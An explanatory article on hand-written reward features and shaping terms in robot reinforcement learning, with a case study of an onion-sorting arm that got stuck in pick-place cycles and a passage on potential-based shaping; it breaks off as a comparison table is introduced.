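# Hand-designed reward features and shaping terms in robot task learning

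## What a reward function is and why engineers build it from features

A reward function is a formula that gives a number to each step of a robot's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, where a machine improves by trial and error, that number is the only measure of whether one way of acting is better than another. Engineers usually write the formula by hand. They pick a few measurable quantities, such as the distance from gripper to object or the torque in a joint, decide how much each one counts, and add them up. Some terms define the task. Others help the robot discover how to do it, or keep the robot from damaging itself in the process. The robot then learns whatever behaviour scores best on the sum, which is not always what the engineer intended.

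### States, actions and a running score

As an example, a robot arm sits at a table with eight wooden blocks and a tray, and its task is to put blocks in the tray. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the joint angles, where each block lies, and whether the gripper is holding anything. An *action* is what the arm does next, such as closing the gripper or moving it a centimetre to the left. The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a fresh start to a stopping point, say 100 steps, after which the simulator or a person puts the blocks back.

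After every action the reward function returns a number, and the policy's job is to make the total large, not just the next number. Most methods also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that the robot maximises the average of

R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The choice of γ matters more than it looks. At γ = 0.99, a block that lands in the tray 100 steps from now is worth about 37% of one that lands there now. At γ = 0.9 it is worth less than 0.003%, and the robot has almost no reason to start on anything slow.

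Learning begins with a policy that acts more or less at random. The algorithm runs many episodes, usually in simulation, and records the results. For each action, it compares the reward that followed with what the policy normally collects from that state, then adjusts the network to make actions that did better than usual more likely. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. The reward is the only part of this loop that refers to blocks or trays.

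### The linear reward

The form that most hand-written rewards take, at least roughly, is a weighted sum:

R(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + θ₂φ₂(s,a) + … + θ_Kφ_K(s,a)

Each φ is a *feature function*, a hand-written measurement of a state and action. Each θ is a *weight*, which sets the feature's sign and importance. Three features might be enough for the arm. The table lists them with their weights and what two imaginary policies do in an average 100-step episode.

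| Feature | Weight | Careful policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block comes to rest in the tray on this step (1 or 0) | +10 | 4 | 6 |
| The gripper strikes the table on this step (1 or 0) | −5 | 0 | 2 |
| Motor effort on this step (0 to 1) | −0.1 | 40 | 70 |

The last two columns show *feature counts*, which are each feature's total over a run, averaged over runs. If the reward is discounted, the counts are too, but this example omits discounting to keep the arithmetic simple. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected score is the sum of each weight times its feature count. The careful policy gets 40 − 0 − 4 = 36 and the hasty one gets 60 − 10 − 7 = 43, so learning favours the hasty policy. If the engineer raises the penalty for a strike from 5 to more than 8.5, the careful policy scores higher.

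Two policies with the same feature counts therefore get the same score, however else they differ. For example, an arm that lowers each block gently and an arm that drops each block from a hand's height can have the same values for these three features. To distinguish them, an engineer has to add a fourth feature.

This formulation became established in robot learning through Abbeel and Ng (2004). In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they assumed a reward linear in known features and showed that the feature counts then fully determine a policy's value. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had already used a linear approximation of the reward for problems with too many states to list. Abbeel and Ng's features depend only on the state, though they note that actions can be included without difficulty. The version above includes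 both state and action, following Arora and Doshi (2018) in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

A linear reward can still represent complicated preferences, because each feature can be any function, including a nonlinear one. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every state and action, the weighted sum can express any reward. Nobody does this on a real robot, so in practice the reward can only include what someone thought to measure.

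### Why not reward success and nothing else?

The obvious alternative is to give a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, which researchers call a *sparse* reward. One advantage is that people can easily judge success, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*. Standard textbook advice also favours rewarding the goal itself rather than the designer's theory of how to reach it, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game.

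Random actions rarely earn a reward that is given only for success. Suppose a robot arm has five actions to choose from and needs ten right choices in a row to succeed for the first time. Choosing at random, it would succeed about once in ten million attempts. Until then, every episode scores zero, so the scores don't show the algorithm which attempts were better. Real tasks are easier in that many different action sequences put a block in a tray, but much harder in that the sequences run to hundreds of steps.

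*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) reports a severe case of this problem. On Unlock, one of six benchmarks for a drone and a robot arm, two standard algorithms (PPO and SAC) never succeeded, and a third, TD-MPC2, succeeded 0.02% of the time. The paper's own method, which optimises a graded measure of how close a run comes to satisfying a formal description of the task, succeeded 87.67% of the time. The standard algorithms did about as well as this method on only two benchmarks, both mostly a matter of reaching a single goal in time. The paper attributes this to the ease of designing a *dense* reward for such tasks, meaning one that varies from step to step and reflects partial progress.

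Sparse rewards can still work, though. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation in a laboratory instrument. Its sparse reward was −1 per step and +100 on reaching the target, with no credit for turning the right way. The agent learned more slowly than with the dense reward but performed equally well by the end of training. Presumably undirected turning reaches the target often enough for learning to start. This is only one instrument, and not a robot arm, but it suggests that the effect of a sparse reward depends on how often the agent succeeds by chance, and can range from slower training to no learning at all.

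### What the extra terms are for

So engineers add terms, most often to guide exploration. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) lists sparse and dense rewards for the same tasks. In the sparse form of one task, a simulated humanoid receives a reward of 1 when its centre of mass rises above 0.5 units, which is taken to mean that it is standing. In the dense form, the reward is the height of its centre of mass, so the robot is rewarded even for getting halfway up. Height is a reasonable proxy for standing when the robot starts on the floor, but this reward also increases if the robot raises its centre of mass without standing up.

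Rewards for pick-and-place tasks usually guide the arm by distance. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) used a reward in a simulated kitchen that subtracts the distance from gripper to object handle and the distance from object to target. Applied to the blocks, this reward draws the gripper to a block and then the block to the tray. But an arm that holds the block in the tray forever keeps both distances at about zero, so it scores as well as one that releases the block. A designer who wants the release has to reward it separately. The dense rewards of ManiSkill, a widely used manipulation benchmark, typically include both parts, which *RDA* (2026) describes as distance-based shaping and success bonuses. Even then, the weights need attention. Nagpal, Krishnan and Yu (2020) treated the weight on the distance term as the thing to engineer for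 a simulated pick-and-place arm.

A term of this kind is a *shaping term*, as opposed to the *task reward*, which specifies what the robot should accomplish. The kitchen paper acknowledges that its hand-designed dense rewards speed up learning at the risk of a worse final policy. Potential-based shaping, one family of shaping terms, has been proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but no such proof exists for a term that simply rewards the robot for being close to something.

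Other terms, called *penalty terms*, are meant to prevent harm or wear. A reward only for filling the tray does not discourage a policy from damaging its motors, the table or someone's fingers. Lee's graduate lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), recommend that a walking robot's reward balance tracking of the commanded speed against energy use, slippage and unsafe body motion. In a simulator, penalty terms give the robot information it could not get otherwise, because a simulated gearbox does not wear out.

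Engineers also use reward terms to shape the style of a robot's motion. A robot can move the same blocks to the same tray in a smooth sweep or a series of twitches, and people who have to stand next to it prefer the sweep. A small penalty on jerky motion encourages the smoother movement. In practice, one term often serves two of these purposes. A torque penalty, for example, protects the motors and also makes the arm look calm. This is one reason it can be hard to tell what a given term was for from a published reward alone.

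*Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a suite of simulated tasks for robots in space, combines these pieces into what it calls a composite reward. Positive terms guide the robot through subgoals (approach the target, orient the tool, make contact), and penalties discourage unsafe or inefficient behavior. The paper acknowledges that reward engineering is "often subjective", and the suite keeps each task's whole reward in one function so that other researchers can replace it.

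Adding a term also carries a risk, because "every reward term creates an incentive", as Lee writes. A wrong sign, a badly scaled weight or a forgotten failure condition can produce a high total even when the task isn't done. Lee therefore advises engineers to watch success, violations and each component separately during training. In the three-feature example, a total of 43 looks like progress over 36, but the total alone doesn't reveal the two dents in the table.

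### Setting the weights, or learning them

Everything so far assumes that an engineer chooses both the features and their weights. Abbeel and Ng doubted that people can choose the weights well. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward for driving well, because they would have to state exactly how to weigh following distance against lane position, speed and everything else. In practice, they said, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Many researchers never face this problem because they work on benchmarks that come with a predefined reward, as Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

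Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids the need to set the weights by hand. Ng and Russell reversed the usual problem by starting from good behaviour and asking what reward it maximises. A person demonstrates the task, and an algorithm fits the weights to the demonstration.

Abbeel and Ng's version compares policies entirely by their feature counts. The algorithm measures the demonstrator's counts and starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains the best policy for those weights, measures that policy's counts and adds the policy to the set. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny margin. Some mixture of the policies in the set then has nearly the same feature counts as the demonstrator, so it must score nearly as well under the demonstrator's true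 weights, whatever those weights are.

The result is a guarantee about behaviour, not about the reward. Ng and Russell had already identified this problem, which they called degeneracy, where many rewards explain the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi note that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. IRL methods therefore need an extra rule to choose among rewards, and the fitted weights give a usable explanation of the demonstration but don't necessarily match what the person wanted.

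Still, the fitted weights can look sensible. Abbeel and Ng tested five driving styles in a highway simulator, each from two minutes of demonstration. With the same features, the weight on collisions was −0.077 for a driver who avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and +0.234 for one who tried to hit as many cars as possible. The policy learned from the second driver crashed at about the demonstrator's rate.

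Abbeel and Ng chose those features by hand. Five of the fifteen described the car's position across the road, including off the road on either side, and ten described the distance to the nearest car *in the current lane*. No setting of the fifteen weights could have expressed a dislike of driving alongside another car, however long a demonstrator showed that preference. IRL learns the weights, but engineers still choose the features by hand. The same is true of the approach's best-known early success, a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot. Arora and Doshi report that IRL learned the pilot's preferences over 24 features.

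A smaller experiment by Abbeel and Ng illustrates how a good feature list supplies information about the task before learning starts. They divided a grid world into 64 regions, made about one in ten of them rewarding, and gave the algorithm demonstrations of an expert moving around. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations to do well when they specified in advance which regions carried any reward, though not how much.

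They also showed that if the list of features is incomplete, so that the true reward is the weighted sum plus a remainder the features miss, the learned policy can fall short of the demonstrator by an amount proportional to the *largest* remainder in any state. They describe this as graceful degradation, which is accurate when the remainder is small in every state. But if the features omit something that matters greatly in a few states, such as a person's hand among the blocks on the table, the remainder is large and the guarantee is nearly worthless, and more demonstrations don't reduce the remainder.

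## Case report: a robot that learned to sort onions and sometimes got stuck

Inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong because a feature is missing, but one onion-sorting robot failed in a way its designers had foreseen and had written a feature to prevent. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) describes the robot in enough detail to work out how this could have happened, though not quite enough to be certain.

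### Two ways to sort onions

Arora and colleagues want robot arms to learn vegetable sorting by watching people do it. At a farm's processing shed, they watched workers remove blemished onions from a line and saw that they kept switching between two techniques. In *pick-inspect-place*, the worker picks up an onion, looks at it closely, and drops it in a bin if it is blemished or puts it back if it isn't. In *roll-pick-place*, the worker rolls many onions without lifting them, which exposes more of their surface, then picks out only the ones that look bad. Rolling is faster but less accurate.

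The researchers described the job as a set of states and actions. The state has four parts:

- where the current onion is (on the table, picked up, held up for inspection, in the bin, or back on the table after inspection)
- where the gripper is
- whether the onion looks blemished, looks good or is still unknown
- whether the robot has predictions for several onions at once

The robot can select a random new onion, pick an onion up, inspect it, bin it, put it back, roll its gripper over the whole batch, or move on to the next onion it has already judged.

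Both techniques share these states, actions and features, and differ only in the weights. The best policy is to inspect onions one at a time under one set of weights and to roll them under another, and it switches somewhere between the two.

### The eight features

Each feature is either 1 or 0. Arora and colleagues state a purpose only for the last feature in the table, but the purposes of the others are fairly clear from their definitions.

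| Feature | Equals 1 when | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BlemishedInBin | the current onion looks blemished and is in the bin | reward the main job |
| GoodOnTable | the current onion looks good and is on the table | reward leaving good onions alone |
| BlemishedOnTable | the current onion looks blemished and is on the table | penalise a missed onion |
| GoodInBin | the current onion looks good and is in the bin | penalise waste |
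| MakeMultiplePredictions | the action judges several onions at once | favour rolling |
| InspectNewOnion | the robot inspects an onion for the first time and judges it | favour close inspection, once per onion |
| AvoidNoOp | the action changes the state | discourage idling |
| PickAlreadyPlaced | the action picks up an onion that the robot has already inspected and put down | prevent endless picking and placing |

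A *no-op* is an action that leaves the state as it was. AvoidNoOp equals 1 for every action that changes the state, so it needs a positive weight to discourage no-ops. PickAlreadyPlaced equals 1 for the unwanted action, so it needs a negative weight.

The two features conflict when the robot enters a *pick-place cycle*, repeatedly picking up and putting down the same onion without progress. Every pick and placement changes the state, so the cycle never includes a no-op. A positive weight on AvoidNoOp therefore rewards each step of the cycle, although whether the cycle outscores real sorting also depends on the other weights. Of the eight features, only PickAlreadyPlaced can make the second pick score lower than the first.

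### Maximum-entropy IRL

Arora and colleagues use maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, to choose among the many rewards that fit the same demonstrations. The method matches the demonstrator's behavior, as measured by the features, and otherwise assumes as little as possible.

First, the algorithm measures the demonstrator's count of each feature k, written φ̂ₖ. It then looks for a probability distribution P(y) over all possible runs y, good or bad, whose average feature counts equal the observed ones. Many distributions satisfy this condition, so the algorithm chooses the most evenly spread one, which has the greatest entropy, −Σ P(y) log P(y). A more concentrated distribution would imply preferences that the demonstrations give no evidence for.

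The solution always has the same form:

P(y) = exp(θ₁f₁(y) + θ₂f₂(y) + … + θ_K f_K(y)) / Z

Here fₖ(y) is the total of feature k over run y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The θs are the multipliers that enforce the matching, and they also act as reward weights, so the expression inside exp( ) is the run's total reward. One extra point of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as likely.

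No formula gives the weights θ directly, so the algorithm finds them by gradient descent. It starts with some weights, computes the policy they produce, and measures that policy's feature counts. The gradient for each weight is the expected count minus the observed count, E[fₖ] − φ̂ₖ, and the algorithm moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose BlemishedInBin totals 4 in an average demonstration but only 1 under the current policy. The gradient is 1 − 4 = −3, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.3. If a feature's count is higher under the policy than in the demonstrations, its weight falls. The weights stop changing when the expected and observed counts match.

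With two techniques in the data, a single set of weights would match the average of two sets of counts and reproduce neither technique. Arora and colleagues therefore have the algorithm divide the demonstrations into groups while it fits a separate set of weights to each group's counts. To prevent a new group for every demonstration, they add a second objective that lowers the entropy of the group sizes. This entropy is zero when all the demonstrations are in one group and about 0.69 when they are split evenly between two, so the algorithm only splits them if that improves the fit enough. The idea comes from the Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model that doesn't need the number of groups to be fixed in advance. The algorithm found two groups in most runs and only one in a few.

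### The simulated arm

The preprint's experiments all run in Gazebo, a robot simulator, where a simulated Sawyer (a single arm with seven joints and a reach of about 1.25 metres) takes the place of the human expert. A batch of onions appears on a table and disappears after a fixed time, which roughly imitates a conveyor belt. The arm has to sort as many onions as it can in that time.

Arora and colleagues first used the expert's own reward to measure how much value the learned policy loses. The loss fell as they added demonstrations, and they call it very low with 64 or more. It was also lower than for two earlier methods. They then averaged the weights from five trials and had the arm sort onions using the averages. *Precision* is the share of binned onions that are blemished, and *recall* is the share of blemished onions that are binned.

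| Technique | Who sorts | Blemished onions binned (of 12) | Good onions binned (of 12) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-inspect-place | Expert | 4 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| Pick-inspect-place | Learned policy | 3 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Roll-pick-place | Expert | 8 | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| Roll-pick-place | Learned policy | 6 | 4 | 60% | 50% |

The learned policies reproduce the main difference between the techniques: inspection is careful and slow, while rolling is quick and sloppy. The inspection policy falls one onion short of the expert, and the rolling policy falls two short. Arora and colleagues call the rolling behaviour satisfactory and are more worried about inspection, because the arm sometimes kept picking up and putting down the same onion. They don't report how often this happened or how much it reduced the number of onions sorted.

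A robot can keep re-picking an onion like this because its policy chooses each action from the current state alone, with no memory of earlier states. If a deterministic policy picks a good onion back up after putting it down, it will do so every time it returns to that state. The cycle continues until chance changes the state or the onions disappear.

### High or low?

Arora and colleagues blame the cycle on the very low weight their algorithm learned for PickAlreadyPlaced. They write that "a high weight for this feature would have avoided this cycle".

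This is backwards under the paper's definition. The feature equals 1 when the robot re-picks an onion, so a high positive weight would reward re-picking, and a very low weight, meaning a large negative one, would have fixed the problem.

The printed advice may be about the weight's size, with the minus sign taken for granted, so that "very low" means close to zero and "high" means strongly negative. Or the program may compute the opposite of the printed definition and return 1 for every action *except* a re-pick, just as AvoidNoOp returns 1 for every action except a no-op. In that case a high weight would be right. The mismatch could also be a simple mistake. The preprint doesn't contain enough information to decide. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the feature, because a robot trained with both the printed definition and the printed advice would earn a bonus for getting stuck.

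On any of these interpretations, the complaint is that re-picking cost the robot too little.

### The physical arm

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee presented a revised version, *Min-Max Entropy Inverse RL of Multiple Tasks*, at the robotics conference ICRA in 2021. They keep the fitting method but change the features and the experiment. The list now has eleven features. It no longer includes PickAlreadyPlaced, and they don't explain why.

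The demonstrations this time are videos of people sorting onions in the laboratory. One neural network classifies each onion as blemished or not, another converts the video frames into states, and the researchers derive the actions from the sequence of states. A physical Sawyer arm then sorted three sets of eight onions, each with four good and four blemished, using weights averaged over ten learning runs.

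For pick-inspect-place, the expert binned 7 of the 12 blemished onions and no good ones (100% precision, 58.3% recall). The learned policy also binned 7 blemished onions, plus one good one (87.5% precision, 58.3% recall). For roll-pick-place, the learned policy matched the expert's 69.2% precision and 75% recall. An older Bayesian method also matched these figures, though it had done clearly worse in the simulated tests, so 24 onions were too few to tell the two methods apart on this technique.

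Arora and colleagues write that the arm still got stuck sometimes, repeatedly picking up and placing a blemished onion without inspecting it. With PickAlreadyPlaced gone, they now suspect two of the new features, PickUnknown (picking up an onion the robot hasn't judged) and PickBlemished (picking up an onion it has judged to be blemished). PickUnknown should have the higher weight for inspection and PickBlemished for rolling, and they think the algorithm got these weights wrong.

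That is plausible, because both features reward picking. A robot that repeatedly lifts a blemished onion and puts it back on the table can collect PickBlemished on every lift and AvoidNoOp at every step in between. It can collect PickUnknown the same way as long as it never inspects the onion. The new list dropped the one feature meant to discourage this cycle and added two that the cycle can trigger repeatedly. Putting the onion in the bin also earns a reward, which with the right weights would easily exceed the reward from cycling, but no feature on the new list distinguishes a second pick from a first.

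A physical robot could also get stuck for reasons unrelated to the reward. If the classifier's label for an onion changed between lifting and lowering, even a robot with a sensible policy might pick the onion up again. Arora and colleagues don't test for this, and they present their own explanation only as a possible cause.

Their text also doesn't match their results. They say the inspecting robot left many onions on the table and so had worse recall, which was true in the 2020 simulation. But in the 2021 results its recall equals the expert's, and the only visible shortfall is one good onion in the bin, which repeated picking doesn't obviously explain.

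### Looking for the weights

The simplest way to settle all this would be to look at the weights, but neither paper gives them. Arora's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, lists the eleven onion features in an appendix without their weights.

The thesis does print weights for a different task, in which robots patrol hallways. One set gives 0.57 to moving to a new grid cell, 0.43 to turning around in a particular stretch of hallway, and zero to everything else. These weights make the patrollers go back and forth indefinitely. That is all a patroller has to do, so a feature that rewards motion suits the task. AvoidNoOp is nearly the same feature, but it is used in a task where endless motion is a failure.

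Arora repeats the 2021 sorting results but not the remarks about repeated picking. The thesis also adds an online version of the method, which learns from the demonstrations in instalments. This version did better than the expert, with 100% precision and 66.7% recall for inspection, and 71.4% precision and 83.3% recall for rolling. Arora explains that it finishes learning sooner and so has more time to sort before the onions disappear. Recall here therefore depends on speed as well as judgement, so a robot could waste time on repeated picking and still match the expert's recall by being quick elsewhere.

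Arora writes in a section on difficulties that designing the features took "a lot of trial and error", which fits with how much the lists changed. Suresh and Doshi (2021) give a third list in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*. They taught a Sawyer arm only the inspection technique, using 12 human demonstrations in which passers-by sometimes blocked the camera.

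| What the feature measures | 2020 preprint | 2021 paper and thesis | Suresh and Doshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blemished onion in the bin | yes | yes | yes |
| Good onion on the table | yes | yes | yes |
| Good onion in the bin | yes | reversed: *not* in the bin | yes |
| Blemished onion on the table | yes | reversed: *not* on the table | yes |
| Judging many onions at once | yes | yes | no |
| First inspection of an onion | yes | yes | no |
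| Any action that changes the state | yes | yes | no |
| Re-picking an onion already put down | yes | no | no |
| Turning to a new onion | no | yes | yes |
| Picking an onion not yet judged | no | yes | yes |
| Picking an onion judged blemished | no | yes | no |
| Clearing the list of judged onions | no | yes | no |

Suresh and Doshi's list has no penalty for re-picking, but it also has no general reward for changing the state. Their arm sorted 50 imitation onions with 92% precision and 77% recall, and they mention no repeated picking. We can't credit the shorter list for these results, because they also used a different learning method and different demonstrations.

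Three of the original eight features described something bad (a good onion in the bin, a blemished onion on the table, a re-pick) and needed negative weights. The 2021 list replaced two of them with their opposites and dropped the third. Every feature on the new list describes something a good sorter does, at least with one of the techniques, so a designer could give them all positive weights.

The fitting procedure may explain this. For two related methods, the thesis gives the full procedure. It starts with random weights between 0 and 1, multiplies each one by a positive factor at every step, and rescales them to add up to 1. A weight can therefore shrink towards zero but never become negative. For the two-technique method, Arora says only that the weights come from gradient descent, which would allow negative values. If the onion program also used the multiplicative procedure, PickAlreadyPlaced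 as printed could never have worked. At best, the algorithm could have pushed its weight close to zero, so that re-picking carried almost no reward or penalty. That would also explain why Arora and colleagues saw a "very low" weight. This is a guess, and checking it would require the group's code, which the thesis links to.

### Weights for behaviour that nobody demonstrates

Even if weights could be negative, PickAlreadyPlaced would be hard to learn from demonstrations. Arora and colleagues don't publish their feature counts, but the difficulty is visible in the gradient.

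A competent sorter doesn't put an onion down and then pick it up again. If no demonstration contains a re-pick, the observed count of PickAlreadyPlaced is zero and the gradient is the expected count, which can't be negative. Each fitting step therefore lowers the weight or leaves it unchanged. By contrast, the demonstrations can raise or lower the weight on BlemishedInBin, because the policy bins too few onions when that weight is too low and too many when it is too high.

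Also, no finite weight makes the counts agree. The maximum-entropy formula gives every possible run some probability, including runs with re-picks, so the expected count reaches zero only when the weight is minus infinity. In practice the weight keeps falling, more and more slowly, until someone stops the program.

A toy model illustrates the speed. Suppose each run has one opportunity to re-pick, and the policy re-picks with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ), where θ is the weight on re-picking. The weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the demonstrator never re-picks.

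| Weight θ | Steps to get there | Chance of a re-pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −2 | about 80 | 12% |
| −4 | about 575 | 1.8% |
| −6 | about 4,100 | 0.25% |

With the same demonstrations, stopping the fitting once the counts agree to within 0.05 gives a weight of about −2.9, while waiting until they agree to within 0.01 gives about −4.6. Arora describes deciding when to stop online learning as another difficulty in the thesis, and says that tuning the thresholds took a lot of time.

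This matters even though the toy policy hardly ever re-picks by the time the fitting stops. The toy policy chooses at random, with better options more likely, whereas the sorting robot follows the best policy for the finished reward. If the penalty of 2.9 is even slightly smaller than the reward the other features give for the cycle, the robot re-picks every time it reaches that state.

The weight can also get stuck much earlier. In the 2021 paper, Arora and colleagues estimate the expected counts by running the current policy and averaging what it does. If the policy happens not to re-pick in those runs, the expected count is zero too, and so is the gradient. The weight then stays where it was, possibly at its arbitrary starting value, which could even be positive.

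Averaging the weights over several runs can produce a policy that none of the runs had if their weights lead to different best policies. If every run's weights lead to the same best policy, the averaged weights do too. Weights that the demonstrations constrain only loosely are the most likely to differ between runs.

The simulated tests in the 2021 paper would not necessarily reveal a problem like this. To measure the error in the learned rewards, the researchers needed "true" weights for the expert, which they got by running an IRL algorithm on scripted examples of the two techniques and checking that the resulting weights reproduced the behaviour. If the scripts never triggered a feature, its "true" weight was as arbitrary as the learned one.

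Demonstrations still contain some information about what they leave out. A sorter who could re-pick onions but never does probably doesn't value re-picking, and maximum-entropy IRL lowers the weight accordingly. But this evidence indicates the weight's sign and hardly constrains its size. Even the sign is uncertain, because other weights can explain the same absence. A sorter with a strong enough preference for new onions will never go back to an old one, whether or not going back carries a penalty.

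Researchers can determine the weight by adding an assumption. Suresh and Doshi put a *prior* on each weight, a bell curve centred on a value they consider likely in advance, and the fitting pulls the weight towards that centre. When the demonstrations provide little evidence about a weight, it ends up close to the centre. In a toy problem about a fugitive crossing a forest, they centred the prior on −1, so a feature without evidence would count as mildly bad. They don't give the centre for the onion task.

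The proofs in Arora's thesis also allow the expected and observed counts to differ by a small amount β. This is mathematically the same as penalising each weight by β times its absolute value, so it stops the endless drift. In the toy model, β = 0.05 gives a weight of −2.9 however long the program runs. This helps, but someone still has to choose β, or the centre of the prior, and for behaviour that nobody demonstrates, that choice largely sets the weight. The engineer is therefore still setting weights by hand, though less visibly, which IRL was supposed to make unnecessary.

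### How far the case goes

In 2020 the onion robot got stuck in a pick-place cycle even though its designers had good demonstrations, a feature written specifically to prevent such cycles, and an algorithm that recovered most of the expert's behaviour. Repeated picking also occurred later on a physical arm with a different list of features, which makes a one-off simulator bug a less likely explanation.

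The evidence for the cause is weaker. In both papers, Arora and colleagues diagnose the problem from the learned weights, and they report no run in which changing only the suspect weight by hand stopped the repeated picking. The zero-count argument shows that their method had no good way to set the weight on PickAlreadyPlaced, but not that this caused the repeated picking. It also can't explain the 2021 failure in the same way, because the demonstrations contain evidence about both suspect features. People do pick up unjudged onions when they inspect and blemished ones when they roll.

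The case also doesn't show how common such failures are. Neither paper counts the cycles, and each sorting result rests on only 24 onions, so one good onion in the bin accounts for the whole drop in precision from 100% to 87.5%. The robot also worked with a small, hand-built set of states, so it could easily return to exactly the same state and repeat the same mistake. A robot that acts on raw camera images and joint angles almost never sees the same state twice, so it might get stuck in quite a different way.

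## Theory: which added terms change the best behaviour

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. Like the onion robot two decades later, it learned to go round in circles for reward. The circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Part of each circle leads towards the goal and earns reward, and the rest incurs no penalty.

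The learning algorithm worked correctly here, because circling did score well. Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each step between positions earns −1, the final step to the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If a shaping term adds 3 for each step between positions toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so moving back and forth between two positions earns a net 1 every two steps. Riding straight to the goal earns 106, and moving back and forth earns more than that after a little over 200 steps.

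### Adding up a loop

This suggests a test that an engineer can do on paper. The engineer picks any sequence of actions that returns the robot to its starting state and adds up the extra reward along the way. If the total is positive, the robot can collect it again by repeating the sequence, and the engineer has to check whether doing so earns more reward than doing the task.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle's problem on a 20 × 20 grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. They gave the learner a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Its performance got worse as training went on, because it found a loop and stopped heading for the goal. At their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left forever is worth about 50, while the shortest route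 of about 40 moves is worth less than 35, even with another 1 for reaching the goal.

The same sum works for the onion robot. Consider only two of its features, and an onion that the robot has already inspected and put back on the table. Suppose each action that changes the state earns *a* (the weight on AvoidNoOp) and each re-pick costs *p* (the size of a negative weight on PickAlreadyPlaced). Picking the onion up earns a − p, and putting it down one step later earns a, so a lap is worth a(1 + γ) − p. A new lap starts every two steps, so each is worth γ² times the one before. Cycling for ever is therefore worth

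(a(1 + γ) − p) / (1 − γ²)

With a = 1 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 10 with no re-pick penalty, about 4.7 with a penalty of 1, and zero with a penalty of 1.9. Standing still earns nothing, so the cycle is better whenever p is below 1.9. The bonus meant to discourage idleness can therefore reward the cycle, and the designer needs a re-pick penalty almost twice as large as the bonus to cancel that reward.

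On these two features alone, steady work still beats cycling for any p above zero, because productive work also changes the state at every step, so it earns *a* just as often and avoids the re-pick penalty. Cycling is better only when work is unavailable or earns too little reward, for example when no onions are left to sort, or when the other six weights penalize the next useful action more than a re-pick. Without the robot's weights, nobody can tell whether either condition held when it got stuck.

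### Paying only for change

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that never has this problem. The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. A step from state s to state s′ then earns

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential is like height on a landscape. The robot gains reward for going uphill and loses it for going downhill, so the gains and losses cancel over a round trip. For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal. In Klassen's row of positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. Rocking back and forth therefore gives −2 per lap, the same as two steps gave before any reward was added.

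*Direct shaping* instead adds the score itself to the reward at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares the two forms on a simulated humanoid, describes the difference as rewarding the current value of Φ rather than an improvement in it.

The proof is short. Along any run, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The robot doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's score changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds however the world responds to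 the robot's actions, so a designer can rely on it without modelling how the gearbox or the onions behave.

To check this with the placed onion, let Φ be 1 when the onion is on the table and 0 when it is in the robot's hand, with γ = 0.9. Picking it up earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and putting it down earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. After discounting, one cycle of picking it up and putting it down earns −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19, and repeating the cycle for ever earns −0.19/(1 − 0.9²) = −1. The table compares this with two other behaviours, counting only the added terms.

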